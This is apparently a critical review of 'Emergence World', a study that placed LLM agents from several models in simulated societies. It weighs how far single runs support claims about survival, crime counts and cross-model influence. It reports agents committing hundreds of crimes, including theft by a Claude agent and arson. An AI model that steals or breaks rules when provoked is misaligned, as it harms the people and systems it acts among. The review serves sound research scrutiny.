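Grok's violation rate might have been lower in the mixed world because of the roles its agents had there. Grok had only three of the ten roles in the mixed world but all ten in its own. If those three are peaceful roles, its rate would fall without any influence from the neighbours. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world, each with a different role, had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a thirteenfold range within one model. Comparing Grok's three roles across both worlds would be a first check and needs no new runs. Rotating the models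 among the roles over several mixed runs would be a better check.

Curvo and colleagues' experiments with mixed fishing crews are small and simple by comparison, but they provide stronger evidence that one model can change another's behaviour, because the researchers ran each mix of models more than once and varied the proportions.

### What Emergence World supports

The study shows that ten agents with a working economy and clear rules can all die within four days, that a population can survive for fifteen days while committing hundreds of crimes, and that a Claude agent can steal when provoked. One run is enough to show that each outcome is possible, and the team has released its prompts and logs so that others can check the results.

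Some of the differences between models are also credible, provided that "several" means at least three and "consistent" covers survival. All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini worlds, while the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds lost all ten more than a week before the run ended. A bad first day probably wouldn't reverse a difference that large. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap between no crimes and Gemini's 683, since Gemini's total rose steadily throughout the run instead of jumping in a single week.

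I would not extend that confidence to the mixed world's totals.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, account for 216 of the 237 violations (91%) that the paper lists for their world. If Flora had died in the first week, the same world might have looked fairly peaceful. Smaller differences between worlds deserve even less weight. Agents made wide use of 82% of the available tools in the mixed world, 77% in the Gemini world and 73% in the Claude world, but with one run per world, we can't tell whether that order would hold if the runs were repeated. The mixed world also had the most unequal distribution of credits, but only three agents were left to share them by the end.

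Two of the broader conclusions go beyond the data. Akkil and colleagues write that the worlds had diverged within the first week, so early warning looks feasible. But by then two of the five worlds had no living agents, so a warning would have come too late for them. The announcement also states that agent societies hit tipping points rather than declining gradually. Five worlds are weak evidence for such a general claim, and one of them ended with three survivors out of ten.

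The most useful missing data probably already exist. A table with one row per run, listing the world, start date, number of survivors, day of each death and number of crimes, would replace "several" and "consistent" with numbers. If there were five runs per model, and every Claude run kept more agents alive than every Grok run, the p-value would be 0.0079. Correcting for the six comparisons among the four models would raise it to 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. With three runs per model, no single comparison could have a p-value below 0.10, even before correction.

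The team should also explain how it chose the representative runs and resolve the conflicting counts. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper's table gives 237. The same table lists 28 arsons by Flora, while an appendix lists 56. After that, new runs would be most useful in the mixed world, because the claim that safe models change when placed with unsafe ones matters most for deployment and currently rests on a single run.
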